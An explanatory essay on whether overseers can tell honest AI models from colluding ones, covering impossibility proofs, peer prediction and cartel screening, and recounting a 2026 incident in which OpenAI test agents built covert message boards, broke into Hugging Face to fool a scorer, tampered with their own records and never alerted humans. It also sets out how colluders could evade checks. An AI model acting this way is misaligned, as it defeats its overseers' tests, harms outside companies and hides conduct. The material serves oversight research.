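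## When an honest model cannot be told from the colluders

A refereed game exposes a liar because the referee does one small step independently. An overseer who can rely only on what the models say is much worse off, and a short proof shows why.

### Three models that accuse each other

Suppose that exactly one of the models A, B and C is honest, and that each says, "I am honest and the other two are lying." If the overseer's rule for deciding whom to believe picks A from this testimony, it would wrongly pick A when B or C is the honest one, because the testimony would be word for word the same. Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem. The three models' chances of being picked add up to 1, so at least one of them has no more than a one in three chance of being believed when it is the honest one.

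Further questions won't help the overseer identify the honest model if the colluders are good enough at acting. Whatever the overseer asks, B can work out what it would say if it were honest and the others were lying, and say that. The proof therefore covers arguments and explanations as well as bare accusations. It doesn't cover claims the overseer can check, so it doesn't apply to refereed games. The overseer may also have prior knowledge from outside the testimony, for example that one company trains its models more carefully than the others.

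Accusations between two models are poor evidence that they aren't colluding. If B and C had vouched for each other, they would have given themselves away, because an honest B would mean that C was honest too, and the overseer knows that only one model is honest. *Being Corrupt Requires Being Clever, But Detecting Corruption Doesn't* (2018), a study of networks whose members report on each other, makes the same point about corrupt parties, whose members have a reason to betray one another if this stops investigators from identifying anyone truthful.

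### How many colluders a group can withstand

Engineers met this problem in the 1960s, in computers whose parts test each other. A working part reports correctly whether the part it tests is faulty, while a faulty part may report anything. Preparata, Metze and Chien (1966), in *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, proved that if up to t of n parts may be faulty, the reports can always reveal which ones only if

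n ≥ 2t + 1.

More than half of the parts must work. The proof resembles the argument about three models. Suppose ten models, up to five of them colluders, report on each other and are split into a red team and a blue team of five each. If the reds are honest and the blues are colluders, the reds vouch for each other and accuse every blue, and the blues can vouch for each other and accuse every red. The overseer may receive the same reports if the blues are honest and the reds are colluders.

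If at most four of the ten models are colluders, the overseer can identify them by asking every model about every other. An honest model never vouches for a colluder, so models that vouch for one another in a circle are either all honest or all colluders. The models in a circle of five must all be honest, because there are at most four colluders. Such a circle always exists, because the six or more honest models all vouch for each other. The overseer can trust everyone in that circle and ask any of them about the rest.

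Sometimes finding one faulty part is enough. Preparata and colleagues arrange five parts in a ring, where each tests the next and at most two are faulty. Suppose A reports that B works, B reports that C works, and C reports that D is faulty. Then D must be faulty. If D worked, C's report would be wrong, so C would be faulty. B would then be faulty for passing C, and A for passing B, which makes three. Finding even one faulty part this way requires a majority of working parts.

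To identify every faulty part, at least t others must test each one, which takes many tests in a large group. *Corruption Detection on Networks* (Alon, Mossel and Pemantle, 2015) showed that identifying almost everyone takes far fewer. If most members are truthful and the tests connect the group well enough, each member needs only a fixed number of tests, however large the group is.

The theorem's assumption that honest models can always recognise a colluder is optimistic. A real reviewer may not know which of the other models are colluding, and a bare majority of honest models would then not be enough.

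### Knights and spies

A version of this problem is a mathematical puzzle. Everyone in a room is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a spy, who may lie or tell the truth. They all know who is who, and an outsider may ask any person about any other. *Knights, spies, games and ballot sequences* (Wildon, 2009) works out how many questions the outsider needs when knights outnumber spies.

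In a room of ten with at most four spies, the outsider could ask everyone about everyone else, which takes 90 questions, and believe the majority each time. Wildon's strategy takes at most 13. The outsider picks a candidate and asks other people about him, one at a time. If four people vouch for him, he is a knight, because otherwise he and his four supporters would all be spies, one more than the limit. If his accusers outnumber his supporters, at least half of them all, counting him, are spies. The outsider then sets this whole group aside and starts again with the others, among whom knights still have a majority. Once the outsider has found a knight, that knight can identify everyone else.

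Spies can make this strategy take as many questions as possible by always telling the truth. A spy's lie may get a knight rejected as a candidate, but each rejected knight saves the outsider a question later. If an overseer tests models in a similar way, the colluders may well answer every question correctly.

In *Searching for knights and spies*, Wildon (2014) showed that seven questions are enough to find a single knight in this room. He also points out that without a strict majority of knights, the outsider may ask every permitted question and still not be certain of anyone's identity.

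### Nine against one

Suppose nine models tell the overseer that a chemical plant's design is safe, and a tenth says it has a faulty valve. If only the tenth is honest, it is heavily outnumbered, so the overseer can't tell from testimony alone whether the design is safe. But the overseer may have had some idea beforehand of how likely the nine were to collude and how likely the tenth was to make a false report.

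Say the overseer gave a 5 percent chance to "nine colluders and one honest model" and a 10 percent chance to "nine honest models and one mistaken or malicious dissenter". Both explanations predict this pattern of answers equally well, and the remaining possibilities don't predict it at all. The probability that the dissenter is honest and right is then

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.10) = 1/3.

So the probability of a conspiracy has risen from 5 to 33 percent, even though nine of the ten models deny it. The number nine doesn't appear in the calculation, because colluders who have agreed on a story provide no more evidence than one of them would.

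The result depends on how often honest models raise false alarms. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that nine colluders are hiding a fault that the tenth model reports. Otherwise, all ten are honest and the design is sound, but each model has some independent chance of objecting by mistake.

| Chance that an honest model objects by mistake | Chance of exactly one objection to a sound design | Chance that a lone dissenter is right |
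|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 84% |
| 1% | 9% | 37% |
| 5% | 32% | 14% |

A lone objection is therefore most valuable when it comes from a reviewer that rarely objects to sound designs.

Lone dissenters are right fairly often even when nobody is colluding. *Minority Sentinel* (He, 2026) had three different language models debate questions from six benchmarks, and when they split, the minority was right about a quarter of the time. The study then trained a small program to decide from the debate records when to overrule the majority, and about 81 percent of its reversals were correct. A language model acting as judge sided with more of the correct minorities but did more harm than good, because it also overruled majorities that were right. However, the debating models were making honest mistakes. Colluders who knew which features of a debate the program relied on could try to fake those features.

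### What a few independent checks change

Even an imperfect test can shift these probabilities a lot. Suppose a laboratory test of the valve gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, whether or not the valve is faulty. Before the test, the odds that the dissenter is right are 1 to 2. If the test finds a fault, the odds are multiplied by 0.8/0.2 = 4 and become 2 to 1, a probability of 67 percent. A second test with the same result, if its errors are independent of the first one's, raises the probability to 89 percent. If the first test instead finds no fault, the probability falls to 11 percent.

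Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, studied a general version of this problem. An analyst has a large dataset, and only a fraction α of it is genuine. The rest may come from an adversary. If α is one half or less, the analyst can't always find the right answer, because the adversary could supply a copy of the genuine data with every value shifted by the same amount.

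But the analyst can often produce a short list of answers that includes the right one. Suppose only 200 of 1,000 readings of the valve's corrosion rate are genuine, and these cluster around the true rate. The other 800 can form at most four false clusters of the same size, which leaves the analyst with about five candidates. If the adversary instead mixes false readings in with the genuine ones, those close to the truth do little damage, and those far from it stand out as a separate cluster. The estimate gets worse as the share of genuine data falls. When genuine readings are in the minority, Charikar and colleagues' upper bound on the error roughly doubles each time that share falls to a quarter of what it was.

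The overseer then needs only a little trusted data to choose from the list, because the number of verified readings required grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. If each check reliably rules out half of the remaining candidates, three checks are enough to choose among five candidates and ten are enough for a thousand. With the three models, an overseer who could test two disputed facts might be able to identify the honest one.

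*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) applies the idea to a manager who pays many people to rate the quality of items. Most of the raters may be dishonest, and they may collude and know exactly how the reliable raters behave. If the manager rates none of the items, the dishonest raters can copy the reliable raters' pattern of scores but assign the scores to different items, and nobody can tell the two groups apart.

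If the manager rates some items, they have a basis for telling reliable raters from colluders. Reliable raters roughly agree, so they form a cluster containing at least a fraction α of all raters, and there can be at most 1/α separate clusters that large. The manager rates a few random items, compares the results with each large cluster and keeps the best match. In practice each person rates so few items that two raters rarely have any in common, and most of the mathematics is about finding the clusters despite this. The manager's work doesn't grow with the number of raters, but halving the tolerated error roughly quadruples it. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) extends the approach to learning a rule with a cut-off from a crowd made up mostly of adversaries.

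These results are less reassuring for an overseer of AI than they first appear. Steinhardt and colleagues assume that reliable raters make independent errors, but even honest AI models tend to make the same mistakes. The manager must also be able to judge an item chosen at random, while the overseer of the plant may be unable to judge any complete design. Finally, the guarantee covers only the average quality of the selected items, which one deadly design among a thousand good ones would barely change.

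### Peer prediction

An overseer who can't check anything might score reports against each other, as Bergemann and colleagues did with two plant reviewers. Economists call this peer prediction. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) introduced the method for product reviews.

In their example, half of all products are good. A good product pleases 85 percent of buyers and a bad one pleases 45 percent. A buyer who dislikes her product should still expect a 54 percent chance that the next buyer will like it. If she were paid for matching the next buyer's answer, she would do better to lie.

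The review site therefore turns her report into a forecast of another buyer's report and scores the forecast. If she reports that she disliked the product, the site forecasts a 54 percent chance that the other buyer reported liking it, compared with 71 percent if she reports that she liked it. Her score is the logarithm of the probability the site forecast for what the other buyer reported. She expects −0.69 if she tells the truth and −0.75 if she lies, so she has no reason to hide an unpopular opinion.

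This works only if the other buyers are honest. If every buyer always reports liking the product, each scores log 0.71 = −0.34, much better than the honest average of −0.63, and no buyer can gain by being the only one to change their report. Economists call this an uninformative equilibrium. Miller and colleagues recognised that raters might collude, and suggested waiting until the reports are in, then choosing at random which ones to compare, and bringing in an outside expert if the ratings look suspicious.

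*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) explains why such equilibria always exist. When the other raters' reports contain no information about quality, a rater can earn a reward only for coordinating with them. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) describes a scheme in which everyone can still give the same uninformative report, but they earn nothing for it and would earn more by reporting honestly.

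Colluders can get around this by coordinating on something that varies. For example, students who grade each other's essays could base their grades on length. Their grades would differ from essay to essay and agree with each other, much as honest grades would, even if nobody read the essays. Gao and colleagues proved that when raters have access to such signals, no scheme in a broad class that relies only on raters' reports can guarantee that honesty earns the highest reward.

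The symmetry argument about the three models has a counterpart in schemes that reward reviewers without verifying their answers. Suppose every reviewer says "safe" when it believes "unsafe", and "unsafe" when it believes "safe". Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, proved that in any useful scheme of this kind, there are some situations where swapping answers earns at least as much reward as honesty. They also designed a scheme in which honesty earns more than any other equilibrium where all reviewers use the same strategy, except for swaps. They consider swaps unnatural and risky because the reviewers would have to coordinate extremely well. That is reasonable for human reviewers, but copies of one AI model might coordinate easily.

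*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) describes a different way to protect minority views. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and the scheme rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. If the ten plant reviewers predict on average that 2 percent will object, a single objection, at 10 percent, is surprisingly common and earns a good score. But nine colluders could predict that 30 percent will object, which would make the same objection surprisingly rare.

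### Peer prediction for language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to language models. Several models answer a question, and a much smaller model, called the expert, reads their answers. If A_s is one model's answer and A_t is another's, the first model scores

log Pr(A_t | A_s) − log Pr(A_t),

which measures how much reading the first answer helps the expert predict the second. The expert never has to decide which answer is right.

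Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The retraining restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model used for scoring had only 135 million parameters. Retraining on the direct verdicts of a judge with 7 billion parameters worked less well. In other tests, direct judging did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times the judge's size, but peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

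A weaker expert can do better because, as Qiu and colleagues explain, a capable expert can predict the second answer largely by itself, while a weak one depends heavily on the answer it has just read. A misleading answer therefore harms the weak expert's prediction more, which lowers the score of the model that gave it. The method also works better in some subjects than others. The correlation between scores and accuracy across topics was above 0.75 in mathematics, physics and biology, but close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

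The theorems in the paper cover a model that deceives alone, and Qiu and colleagues say that collusion needs further research. In one experiment with four models and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive model scored worse than the honest ones, but when two or three were deceptive, they scored better. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest models still scored better when two of the four were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were. The deceptive models had only been told to deceive, so models that had agreed on a common lie might have scored higher still, because each one's answer would help the expert predict the others'.

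An overseer who can make some trusted checks may do better without peer prediction. Gao and colleagues analyse a simple scheme in which a trusted evaluator occasionally grades an item and the rater is rewarded for agreeing with that grade, while all other items earn a fixed reward. Honesty is then each rater's best strategy whatever the others do, because a rater's reward doesn't depend on the others' reports. Gao and colleagues show that this takes fewer trusted checks than combining such checks with any of the peer-prediction schemes they examined. But as with rewards for informing, the reward must outweigh what a colluder would gain from a successful lie.

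### How identification fails

If honest models aren't in the majority, the overseer needs something besides testimony to distinguish them from colluders. Six conditions can make this impossible:

1. The dispute contains no claim that anyone can check in time. For example, one model warns that a new tax will ruin a region's industry within twenty years, the others deny it, and parliament votes next week.
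2. The colluders can imitate honesty. When the honest model backs its warning with detailed laboratory records, they respond with equally detailed records that they have invented.
3. The honest model can't see the flaw, or can't show it to anyone. It may distrust a design in the way that a strong chess player distrusts a position without being able to name the losing move. Colluders can create this situation deliberately with the kind of obfuscated argument that Barnes and Christiano built for physics questions.
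4. The colluders can forge messages. A colluder that runs the mail system could send the overseer a retraction in the honest model's name. Digital signatures prevent this only if the colluders can't get hold of the signing key.
5. The colluders behave well on everything the overseer checks. If they lie about one design in 500 and the overseer checks 50 at random, the lie has a 90 percent chance of going unnoticed. If they can predict which 50 the overseer will check, it is certain to.
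6. None of the models is honest. Three colluders can each claim to be the only honest one, and their testimony will be identical to that of A, B and C. An overseer who assumes that one of them must be telling the truth will end up trusting a liar.

The overseer can do the most about forged messages and predictable checks, by taking the same precautions as in a refereed game. Better procedures can't make up for having no honest model or settle a claim that nobody can test.

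### Acting on an objection without knowing who is right

The overseer of the plant doesn't need to know which model is honest to decide whether to build. Suppose that building a bad design costs 100 and giving up a good one costs 1. If the design is bad with probability p, building it has an expected cost of 100p, and stopping has an expected cost of 1 − p. The overseer should stop whenever

100p > 1 − p,

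which means whenever p is above 1/101, or about 1 percent.

In the nine-against-one case, p is one third. Building would cost 33 on average and stopping only 0.67, so the overseer should stop, even though the dissenter is probably wrong. A conclusive test of the valve would be better than either if it cost less than 0.67. Stopping is also better than building in every row of the table of false alarms, where the dissenter's chance of being right is at least 14 percent.

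So a single honest model can protect an overseer who can't tell which model is honest, as long as the overseer takes lone objections seriously. But a malicious model can exploit this by objecting to every plan. Suppose the overseer considers 1,000 plans, one of which is bad. The table compares the total loss under two policies when one model reliably objects to the bad plan but also to some or all of the good ones.

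| Policy | The model objects to 1% of good plans | The model objects to every plan |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out every plan | 100 | 100 |
| Stop at every objection | 10 | 999 |

If a model objects to every plan, stopping whenever it objects produces losses about ten times as large as those with no reviewers. Its objections carry no information, because it makes them whether or not the plan is bad. Bad plans are so rare here that an objection is worth acting on only if the model is about ten times as likely to object to a bad plan as to a good one. The overseer would therefore do better to ignore a model that objects to more than a tenth of good plans, even if it also objects to every bad one.

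An overseer who can see from a model's record that it always objects can stop consulting it. This is harder if several colluders take turns objecting. The overseer might then halt a plan only when at least two models object, and the one honest model could no longer block a bad plan by itself.

Penalizing models for false objections would discourage this, but the overseer would need a way to check which objections are false. The overseer could instead limit each of the ten models to, say, ten objections per thousand plans. Nine saboteurs could then block at most 90 good plans, for a loss of 90, slightly less than the loss from letting the one bad plan through. But if the colluders also write the plans, they could submit eleven bad ones, and the honest model would have no objection left for the eleventh.

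## What AI agents have done when they could coordinate

A single honest model can protect an overseer only if it speaks up. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security holes, more than a thousand AI agents that it meant to keep apart found a way to send each other messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some wrote that the attack was wrong, but none of them told a human.

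OpenAI let three outsiders examine the Hugging Face incident. Two were staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day as their report.

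### How it began

In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". The test's makers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are unintentionally impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. A task from that set was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a task outside it.

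Agents had been leaving each other messages since May, when one in a training run put a note in a shared store of software packages, asking whether anyone had a file it needed. According to OpenAI's technical report, a team noticed some of this activity in late May. On 27 June, staff investigating a security alert traced it to agents using the store as a message board, and advised that the test didn't need to stop. The store crashed a week later, and rebuilding it incidentally erased the messages. The managers in charge of the response still didn't understand that agents were talking to each other, and testing resumed on 7 July.

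The next day, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help where other agents could see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One agent reacted to the discovery by writing "OH MY GOD!" in its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts.

### What the agents were after

Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But some had read the paper that describes the test, and they expected a scorer to check the record of each agent's actions and reject any flag obtained illegitimately. Most of the agents' joint work over the next few days went into trying to fool this scorer. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI wasn't using one, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

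The agents turned to Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. On 10 July, an agent posted login details it had found on the public internet, and on 11 July another breakthrough drew in the rest of those who joined. In all, over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board by then joined. The investigators had a model sort the reasons that 100 agents expressed as they joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several reasons.

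| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Open-ended exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting or replacing the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or strengthening the group | 21 |

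The investigators did not have time to check this sorting in detail. Wijk and colleagues also found that in about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents altered parts of their own records in what looked like small tests. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use.

The agents obtained production credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories in the attack. The attack slowed early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running simultaneously. The investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July, and OpenAI linked its own agents to the intrusion a week later.

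This was collusion by the definition used here, because the test was meant to measure what each agent could do alone and the agents' cooperation defeated that purpose. It resembles the case of ten agents pooling their exam answers, except that these agents also broke into another company to do it.

### How they organised

Much of the organisation grew out of one handover. A new agent announced that it had the same task as the agent that started the board, and a much larger compute budget. The older agent sent it a file of notes, and the new agent then spent days assigning work to others. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to it.

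The agents made up rules as they went. One could post "hold" to ask the others to leave something alone, or "veto" to stop a plan. When the agent in charge of a shared file stopped responding, a teammate looked up what others had done in the same position, announced a countdown, and took over only after nobody objected. The absent agent later returned and thanked it. Others followed the rules less carefully. One announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead. Agents also overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause.

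These agents mostly worked together without verification, although the theory of how AI systems might trust each other emphasizes it, whether by reading code or by building a common successor. They gave away discoveries that had no bearing on their own tasks and rarely struck explicit trades, and the investigators noticed no free-riding. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posed as another, at least 19 agents adopted cryptographic signatures to prove who they were. They sent 429 signed messages that day, a tiny share of the traffic, and one agent seems to have acted on a signature without checking it.

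The agents may have needed so little assurance because they were so alike. About 95 percent ran on a single research model that OpenAI never meant to release and describes as highly persistent, and nearly all the others ran on the released model GPT-5.6 Sol. The first request for help was so terse that an outsider could hardly have followed it, yet other agents quickly joined in. Two agents separately invented personal mailboxes about five hours apart. The agents also had little reason to compete, because one agent's passing score took nothing away from another's, so the prisoner's dilemma is a poor model of their situation.

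### Why some agents risked their own tasks

Some of the group's experiments could ruin the task of the agent that ran them. In an early case, an agent volunteered for a test that might crash it beyond recovery. It said it would report back but never did, and within ten minutes the other agents were warning each other not to repeat the test.

Recruiters looked for agents with little to lose. An agent that had already seen its flag by illegitimate means called itself "poisoned", since it expected the scorer to notice and fail it whatever it did next. One poisoned agent promised to run an experiment, on the grounds that agents ought to obey the collective, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent wrote that the poisoned agent had no score left to lose, that the result would save hundreds of others, and that it should honour its commitment. The reluctant agent reasoned that its gut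 said not to throw away its remaining budget, but apparently ran the experiment anyway.

Even a very slight concern for other agents would be enough to produce this behavior, so it isn't necessarily self-sacrifice. Suppose an agent has a 2 percent chance of passing its own task, and its experiment would on average enable one other agent to pass. Giving up its own chance to run the experiment is worthwhile if it values the other's success at more than 2 percent of its own. With a 50 percent chance of passing, it would have to value the other's success at more than half its own. The agent that first proposed one line of risky experiments seems to have made this kind of comparison. It judged that its own version was more likely to spoil its task than to teach the others anything, and removed it minutes before submitting.

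### Agents that objected, and none that reported

The investigators searched all of their roughly 1,300 transcripts for any agent that tried to warn a person or thought about it. They found ten candidates, some of them false alarms. Between three and six agents had considered alerting humans, but none did.

Ignorance doesn't explain the agents' silence, because in the smaller samples that the investigators checked for this, agents often wrote that their actions were outside the task. The investigators found no agent in those samples that thought the attack on Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent noted that attacking outside systems was beyond its intended scope, then continued because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

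Some agents held back. One decided that another agent's activity was malicious and that it should keep away. OpenAI describes others that "walked away" from the board, and some that took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. Another agent kept using stolen Hugging Face credentials but would not delete or restart the company's machines.

In the clearest case of one agent restraining another, an agent that had gained access to an email account considered writing to a researcher to ask for access to their private dataset. It was unsure whether this would be proper, so it asked the board to consent or veto. A second agent vetoed the email as social engineering, meaning the manipulation of a person to get past security, and the first agent dropped the idea. Wijk and colleagues think the second agent probably took part in the attack itself, in which hundreds of agents were breaking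 into a company at the time.

Agents could also lead their peers to set aside objections. One agent wanted to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but paused, reasoning that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued.

The few agents that thought of alerting a human had three main reasons for not doing it, according to the model that analysed their transcripts. Some decided that reporting wasn't their task. Some saw no way to reach anybody and didn't look for one. Others reported to the message board instead, as if it were a reasonable authority. One of these agents had found a private key in some logs and urgently called on the other agents to contain the problem.

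This suggests that an overseer can't rely on a large group containing at least one informant. If each of 1,200 agents had independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting, the chance that none would report would have been 0.99¹²⁰⁰, or about six in a million. Either each agent's chance was far below 1 percent or their decisions were closely linked, and both are likely because so many near-copies were in the same situation. The agents that declined to take part did not help the overseer much, because the attack could continue after losing many participants and only a report to a human would have threatened it.

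Still, nobody had told these agents to report wrongdoing, offered them a reward for it or given them an obvious person to tell, so they may have stayed silent for lack of a channel rather than out of loyalty. Researchers could test this by putting the same model in the same situation with a working way to contact a person. They could also vary whether the wrongdoer is a copy of the model, a model from another company or a human.

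The incident is only indirect evidence about what researchers call peer preservation, in which a model shields another model from shutdown or a poor grade. The agents worked to get each other passing scores they hadn't earned. But none of them had to grade another, so none had to choose between protecting a peer and doing its duty to the overseer, a choice the reviewers of a chemical plant would face.

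### An investigation that relied on a participant

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the message board had 1.2 million entries, far more than three people could read. They gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The agents used about $400,000 of computation and wrote well over a thousand pages.

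Wijk and colleagues are less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand, because they relied on AI agents for the analysis. They say they could not have done the work without AI in the time they had. The analysis agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, such as missing a large amount of data and inventing differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. One described an agent's attempt to slip malicious code into Hugging Face's systems without making clear that the attempt was deceptive. The investigators saw no case of the model lying to them, but they doubt they would have caught it, and they note that reading about collusion might have made colluding more salient to the model.

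These doubts affect some findings more than others. The finding that no agent raised the alarm doesn't depend entirely on the model's honesty, because a person who had been alerted would probably have remembered. The count of three to six agents that considered raising the alarm is less reliable. The doubts matter most for the reassuring finding that agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks but only rarely, and weakly, about hiding from people. A biased or colluding analyst would have produced the same result.

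Greenblatt's word for the audit, "slop-vestigation", appears in the discussion of a later benchmark, *How good are slop-vestigators*. The benchmark measures how well models can reproduce an investigation's findings when given its data. A commenter pointed out that real investigators must also decide what evidence is missing and how far to trust the logs.

OpenAI set other limits on the investigation. It chose the dates, agreed with the investigators on seven questions to answer, and could remove confidential details. The investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. Their remit did not cover the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, between 13 and 19 July, or how training had produced the behaviour.

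### A second message board

In September, independent researchers searching the public internet for AI agents found another group. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 2026) describes about 18,000 posts on a small German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents gave themselves 3,700 different names over six weeks, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). They were looking up facts on the web and used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions, although OpenAI had tried to block them from writing anything to the internet.

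Von Arx and colleagues say the agents "colluded", meaning that the agents helped each other do better on their task in ways OpenAI hadn't intended. This definition is looser than one that requires a plot against an overseer, but it fits the exam case well.

Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that the agents began posting on the wiki on 24 May, and that a human moderator cleared up their pages on 2 June. From 16 June they made about 13,000 edits in a week. On 19 June they noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and began saving backup copies of their messages under names starting with "ZZZ". Three days later the activity stopped, presumably because OpenAI ended the run. The moderator was not the agents' overseer and may not have known they were AI agents.

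The agents' messages suggest they were short of time. Each task apparently had a time limit, and when one agent left an answer behind, the next didn't have to work it out. Von Arx and colleagues think these agents were probably a separate group from the one that attacked Hugging Face.

Other researchers soon traced activity to more sites. Fortune (2026) reports nearly 30 edits on a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had built, and more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites, where agents were coordinating on a task about Iowa cancer statistics. Reuters, quoted by Willison, reported that OpenAI officials had known about the German wiki for weeks without disclosing it, and that some staff met resistance when they tried to widen the investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

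### A warning, or a by-product of the test

Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, gives the most alarmed assessment by anyone who saw the transcripts. Six months earlier, the typical documented case of cheating was a single agent that edited a test or opened an answer file. Compared with that, she writes, this incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", though she calls this her personal view. She expects that within about six months, agents will be able to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company. Such an operation might then recruit newer models, weaken the systems meant to detect it, and gain control as the company handed over more of its work. She concedes that these agents weren't trying very hard to hide, but thinks they easily could have if they had been trying to fool people instead of a scorer.

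Almost none of the agents wrote about alerting a human, so the transcripts don't support the claim in *How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal* that the vast majority explicitly chose loyalty to other AIs over humans. Investigators sorted some of the agents' reasons for joining the attack, and interest in the scorer was far more common than interest in helping peers. A commenter on Cotra's essay offers a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found communication and concealment useful for that.

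OpenAI also leans toward the simpler explanation. Its technical report calls the incident an "outlier scenario" in which impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from peers coincided. The report traces the messages to training. OpenAI teaches its models to delegate work to other agents through an official tool. In rare cases, agents without the tool found their own channels, and training then rewarded this behaviour. In one training run that contributed to the main model, serious forms of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

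The company had also left off many of its usual protections. When it later gave models the instructions and surrounding software from its products, their tendency to break into infrastructure during the test fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons. It believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, calls the incident a systems problem more than an alignment problem and would like it written up like an air-crash report. He agrees with the neuroscientist Anil Seth that describing agents as giddy or self-sacrificing treats them too much like people. That warning is fair, since an agent that writes "altruistic" in its chain of thought may be reproducing the way people talk about teamwork. But agents did run experiments that ended their own chances, and that behaviour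 needs explaining whatever it is called. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the company's report, argues instead that OpenAI treats a deeper problem as a mostly prosaic one.

The ordinary causes are well supported, particularly because messages were concentrated on tasks that no model had solved. But developers will keep setting tasks that turn out to be impossible, training models to work together and running thousands of copies at once, so the behaviour could recur. The German wiki also weakens the claim that July was an outlier. Agents there built a message board too, although they were doing a different kind of task, apparently under time pressure. Both groups seem to have come from one company, so they may share a quirk of its training. But Wijk and colleagues mention reports of similar improvised boards among other companies' agents, and Clark (2026), in *Import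 AI 472*, expects such channels to become more common as models improve.

Neither incident provides evidence that the agents shared a long-term aim against people. They were trying to get passing scores, and they colluded against a machine that most of them had only read about. They were also nearly all alike, so an overseer can learn little from them about whether systems from rival developers with conflicting goals would cooperate. Nobody had trained or asked the agents to check one another, so the events in July did not test Christiano's view that developers can train models to be useful critics, whatever those models might otherwise prefer.

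## Detecting collusion without following the reasoning

The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote out much of their planning in words people could read. But models can also hide information in ordinary text, as Idowu and colleagues note, so reading their messages isn't enough. An overseer who can't judge whether a claim about a valve is true might still detect coordination by looking for patterns in the models' behaviour that independent models wouldn't produce, or by measuring what happens inside the models.

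### How competition authorities screen for cartels

Competition authorities rarely know what a school roof should cost, but they can check whether the bids for it look like bids from competing firms. Suppose four builders bid 92, 100, 107 and 115. The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the bids are, is about 8 percent of the average. In another town, four builders have agreed that one of them will win with a bid of 118, and the others bid 121, 122 and 123. The standard deviation of these bids is 1.5 percent of the average. The OECD's *Data Screening Tools in Competition Investigations* (2022), a survey of such tests, lists low variation in prices as a common warning sign of collusion. Other signs include market shares that never change, identical prices, and winners who repeatedly subcontract part of the work to losing bidders.

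Honest bids also move together, for example when steel gets more expensive, so a more careful test accounts for costs. An analyst estimates how each builder's bids depend on known costs, then checks whether the unexplained parts of the bids are correlated. If one builder bids unusually high whenever another does, and known costs don't explain it, the two may be coordinating.

Different cartels leave different traces. A small spread between bids is a warning sign, but so is a large gap between the winning bid and the losing ones. The OECD concludes that no single screen can catch every kind of cartel, and that combining several works better.

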